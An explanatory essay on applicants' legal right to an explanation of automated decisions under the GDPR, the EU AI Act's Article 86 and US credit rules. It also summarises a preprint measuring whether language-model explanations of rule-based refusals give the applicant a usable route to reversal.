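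Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to tell CK more. The agency refused, citing trade secrets, and lost in court in 2019. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, then decided that the agency had already disclosed enough, although it had added nothing since. CK sued again. This time the Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed what she needed: the data the agency had used, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to disclose scores it had calculated with the same rule over one year, so that CK could check all this.

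The Court of Justice instead held that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a company cannot meet the duty by handing over an algorithm or describing every step of the calculation. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse a company from this duty. CK must be able to understand which of her personal data the agency used.

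The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result. This would suit a language model better than a statement of principles. Nobody can read a hiring model's principles off its parameters, but the company can edit the engineer's résumé and run the model again. It would have to do this rather than ask the model which changes would reverse the decision, since models often answer that question incorrectly. It would also have to choose the edits honestly. If a man's name on the same résumé would have got her an interview, the company should tell her.

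The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to check that the explanation is true. It noted that any company could otherwise send a false one. The Court of Justice did not adopt that test, but it did rule that the agency must explain the difference between the favourable result it reported to her and the unfavourable one it had given the phone company. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case. The Court also held that Austria could not keep its rule that trade secrets normally defeat a request.

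An applicant therefore has a right to a true explanation, but she may need an official to find out whether she got one. If the decision came from a language model, the official would need at least the exact prompt, the model version and the settings, because nobody can rerun the decision without them.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not cover the engineer if the recruiter really weighed the model's output against other evidence. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that people make with the help of an AI system. Under that article, she would address her request to the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), which here is the company that turned her down, not the model's developer.

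She has a right to an explanation under Article 86 only if the company based its decision on the output of a high-risk system of a kind listed in the Act's Annex III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives employment, education and access to essential services as examples of the listed fields. The decision must also have legal effects or affect her to a similar degree, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Other EU or national laws can create exceptions. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so for a fully automated decision she would rely on the GDPR.

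If she qualifies, the company owes her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. These need not include the causes of the model's output. Suppose the recruiter read the model's recommendation to reject her, looked at her résumé and rejected her for lack of experience. The company could explain the system's role and the main elements of the recruiter's decision by saying that the model recommended rejection and the recruiter decided based on her experience. She still would not know why the model recommended rejection. A court might require more, since the Court of Justice interpreted "meaningful" in the GDPR broadly.

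### Whether Article 86 already applies

As the law is worded, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date. An unofficial copy of the provision, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, still shows that date. In July 2026, the EU postponed part of the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. For the systems in Annex III, it postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86.

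The reasons for the delay also do not fit Article 86 well. The Omnibus mentions a lack of technical standards and national authorities. A developer might need a standard to test a system for accuracy, but an employer does not need one to tell an applicant why it turned her down.

Article 86 concerns high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, has been postponed. A company could therefore argue that until December 2027 no system is legally high-risk and nobody can use the right to an explanation. The engineer could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

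The other ground, in the amended Article 111(2), could matter for longer. The Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts a private employer from Article 86 if it uses an existing screening tool, perhaps for as long as the tool keeps its design. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

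Commentators describe the scope of the postponement differently. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the general date has not changed, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* applies the new dates to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. The law firm SZA writes more broadly that the rules on high-risk systems have been postponed for companies that provide or deploy them, a description that could include Article 86. The narrower reading fits the text better, but the engineer would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone before a court has ruled on existing systems.

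### Refusing credit in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires American lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. It would help the engineer if a bank refused her credit, but not if an employer turned her down. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) cites the official interpretation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for the regulation, as it stood in October 2026. A notice must state the principal reasons, and the Bureau advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

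Lenders often choose these reasons from standard codes. According to Arunkumar V's summary of the research, the codes are based on the assumption that a person can change one thing at a time, and they often name factors that could not alter the decision if changed. However, in user studies where each refusal had a single reason, reason codes helped people obtain a different outcome as often as counterfactual explanations did.

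### Good reasons and real reasons

A company might object that an applicant needs good reasons for a decision, not an account of what caused it. Whether the engineer should have had an interview depends on the job's requirements and her qualifications, not on what happened inside a network. Similarly, a mathematical proof is valid however the mathematician found it, and an appeal court examines a judge's written judgment rather than the judge's private thoughts. On this view, good reasons justify a decision whether or not they influenced the person or machine that made it, and the applicant is owed only the chance to read and dispute them.

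The argument works well where the rules leave no choice, as when an applicant lacks a compulsory licence.

But most hiring involves choice. With 200 applicants for 20 interviews, an employer can find a respectable reason to reject almost anyone. "Too little experience" may be a good reason to reject the engineer, but an equally good reason to reject a man who got an interview. To find out whether the company treated them alike, someone has to ask what caused the different outcomes. The justifications for accepting Williams and rejecting Baker were plausible, but they did not show what caused the difference.

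A similar problem arises when she challenges the decision. Suppose she proves that she has four years of experience, not one. The company can correct the date and run the model again, which might change the result if the model relied on her experience, but not if it relied on her college. A defender of justifications could reply that the company should bind itself to its stated reason and withdraw the rejection if that reason is wrong. That would give her something real to dispute, but unless the company also had to state all its reasons at the start, it could reject her again for another one.

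For decisions covered by the GDPR, the Court of Justice has largely settled that an explanation must describe the principles "actually" applied to the person's data. Dun & Bradstreet might have been able to give good reasons for refusing CK a phone contract, but those would not have been an account of the principles it applied to her data. The Court argued that people cannot properly contest a decision unless they understand the reasons "which led to that decision", meaning the reasons that caused it. It rejected a description of every step and requires an account that is short, true and useful for challenging the decision.

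A company could satisfy both sides by actually basing its decisions on its good reasons. It could write its requirements as rules, have an ordinary program apply them, and use a language model only to explain the result. The company would then have a record of the principles it applied, but the explanation could still be inadequate for the applicant.

### A true reason that does not help

Arunkumar V studied this arrangement in a single-author preprint. In one case, a family applying for public housing in the United States has more than $100,000 in net assets and also owns a home suitable to live in. Under the federal rules, either fact is enough for a refusal. Given the rules and the application, the small open model Gemma-4-12B explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit.

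The explanation is true and cites the right regulation. But if the family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, it will get a second refusal, this time because of the home. The explanation does not provide recourse, a change the affected person can make to turn the refusal into an acceptance.

The preprint defines a property called recourse validity. Let *x* be the application, *D* the program that decides, and *C* the set of facts that the explanation cites as reasons. Let *G* be the facts that define what the person is asking for, and let Δ be the facts in *C* that are not in *G*. Then:

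RV = 1 if some application *y*, identical to *x* except in Δ, gives *D*(*y*) = "allow"

RV = 0 otherwise

An explanation is recourse-valid if changing only the facts it cites could reverse the decision. The definition excludes *G* because a student who can succeed only by applying for something else still has not obtained the grant they applied for.

The housing explanation cites only the assets. Every application that differs from the family's only in assets still includes the home, so the program refuses them all and RV is 0. If the explanation had also cited the home, RV would have been 1.

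### When one reason is enough

A reason here is a set of facts that is enough for a refusal by itself, but would not be if any fact were removed. The family's refusal has two reasons, {assets} and {home}. An explanation is recourse-valid exactly when it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason. If it cites no fact from one of the reasons, the facts in that reason stay the same and still force a refusal. When it does cite a changeable fact from every reason, the facts left unchanged do not contain a complete reason, so some change to the cited facts will avoid the refusal.

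Giving one true reason is therefore enough only if that reason shares a changeable fact with each of the others. Suppose an office system refuses to open a file for two reasons. The first is that the user is not on the project team and the file is confidential. The second is that the user is not on the project team and is working from home. Joining the team removes both reasons, so an explanation that gives either one is enough. Assets and a home share no changeable fact, so an explanation has to give both.

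Arunkumar V converted seven real rule systems into programs. Four control access to documents or computer systems, and the other three decide eligibility for food assistance, public housing and student aid. Because each program has a limited number of possible inputs, all of them could be checked. In six of the systems, in 95 to 100% of refusals with two or more reasons, no single reason gave the person a way to reverse the decision. The exception was a set of rules modelled on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the reasons for refusal share a fact about the user's role.

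Overlapping grounds for refusal are common in the benefit rules. Of the 3,108 combinations of facts that lead to a refusal of food assistance, 2,176 have at least two reasons for refusal. These combinations are possible cases, so the counts do not show how often real applicants are refused on more than one ground.

The same thing could happen to the engineer if, as in the attribution example, her short experience and her unfinished degree were each nearly enough for a rejection. Her case is also harder to analyse than the family's, because a language model makes the decision itself and nobody has an exact list of the reasons. In the housing case, the model only explains a decision made by known rules, so anyone can compute the reasons exactly.

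### Correct explanations and useful ones

The main experiment used 420 cases, half of them with several reasons for the refusal. Twenty language models, ranging from small open ones to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, produced 141,750 explanations. Another model, Qwen3-14B, listed the facts each explanation cited, and the program tested whether changing them could reverse the decision. The author labelled 200 explanations by hand and reached the same verdict on recourse for 95% of them.

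Since the rules are known, it is also easy to check whether an explanation gives a correct reason. Arunkumar V used the AUROC to measure how well that check picks out the explanations that offer recourse. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen explanation that offers recourse scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, with ties counted as half. A perfect check would score 1 and a coin toss 0.5.

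When a refusal had one reason, checking for a correct reason worked very well on the small open models' explanations, with an AUROC of 0.93. When a refusal had several reasons, the AUROC across all 20 models was 0.49. Of the 17,859 explanations that contained at least one true reason in full, 37% cited only facts that the person could have changed in any way and still been refused.

Using a language model as the judge did not help when it had to rate correctness. Three judges gave 84 to 89% of a sample of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings identified the useful ones only slightly better than chance. When the judges instead had to say whether the refusal would be reversed if the person changed exactly the facts named, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97, Gemma-4-31B 0.92 and Qwen3.8-27B only 0.67. An agency would therefore have to test a judge against known answers before relying on it.

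These results show that an explanation's usefulness and faithfulness can differ. The explanation about the family's assets accurately reports a rule the program applied, and it would be enough for someone who only wanted to know whether the refusal was lawful. It may not meet the GDPR's requirement in the CK case, because an account of the principles actually applied should arguably include every rule that independently led to the refusal. The Court did not have to decide that point.

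### Getting a model to give every reason

When a case had several reasons, the share of explanations that offered recourse ranged from 23% for Gemma-3-12B to 99% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. This share fell in every group of models as the number of reasons grew. The last column of the table shows the average number of facts a person would have to change to get a different decision.

| Reasons for the refusal | Small open models | Small open models asked for every rule | Four open models with reasoning on | Five leading commercial models | Facts to change |
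|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% | 2.9 |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% | 4.5 |

Only 34 cases had four or more reasons, so the bottom row is the least certain. It still raises a question about the American advice on credit refusals, because if each reason concerned one fact, a notice with four reasons would often leave out something the applicant had to change. However, none of the seven rule systems concerns credit.

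Four open models offered recourse 89 to 99% of the time when they reasoned before writing the explanation, compared with 40 to 77% with little or no reasoning. The preprint does not examine the reasoning texts, so the cause of the gain is unclear. The models also cited slightly more facts when they reasoned, but the increase was far too small to account for the gain.

Adding a sentence to the prompt that told the models to name every rule or missing permission that caused the refusal also helped. All 14 open models that had scored below 90% improved, by 14 to 61 percentage points, and Gemma-3-12B rose from 23% to 84%. Arunkumar V tested two models with both reasoning and this instruction. They scored 97 to 98%, and still scored 84 to 90% when there were four or more reasons.

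In their longer explanations, most of the small models also cited more facts that played no part in the refusal. Recourse validity does not penalise this. An explanation that listed every changeable fact in the application would get a perfect score whenever any recourse existed, though it would be useless to the applicant. Recourse validity therefore needs to be paired with a second measure, such as the share of cited facts that belong to a real reason.

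Nine of 11 small models did better when the prompt asked for an explanation to the applicant, at whatever length was needed, instead of the standard two to four sentences for an audit log. Most of the gain came from the extra length rather than the change of reader.

Asking three small models to tell the person exactly what would need to change, which is close to what the Court of Justice suggested for CK, barely affected their scores. Arunkumar V then applied the recommended changes and ran the decision program again. Between 81 and 86% of the explanations recommended a usable change, but the recommended changes reversed the refusal only 17 to 21% of the time. A company that wanted to follow the Court's suggestion would do better to compute the change with the program and use the model only for the wording.

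The same models did best when the program gave them a complete list of reasons to explain, offering recourse 95% of the time on average. Models do much worse when they have to explain a decision without seeing the rules. Gemma-4-31B fell from 97% to 58% across all the systems and from 100% to 15% on public housing. In access control, it may be reasonable to withhold some reasons, since a full list also helps an intruder learn the rules. For benefits, Arunkumar V argues that disclosure is better on balance, because an applicant who fixes only one of three problems loses time and money before the next refusal.

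Some people cannot get a different decision because they were refused for reasons they cannot change, such as being too young or having a conviction that bars them permanently. With such facts held fixed, 45 to 86% of the benefit refusals that had several reasons offered no recourse, depending on the programme. In those cases, the useful explanation is that nothing the applicant can change will help. The preprint did not measure whether the models' explanations included this.
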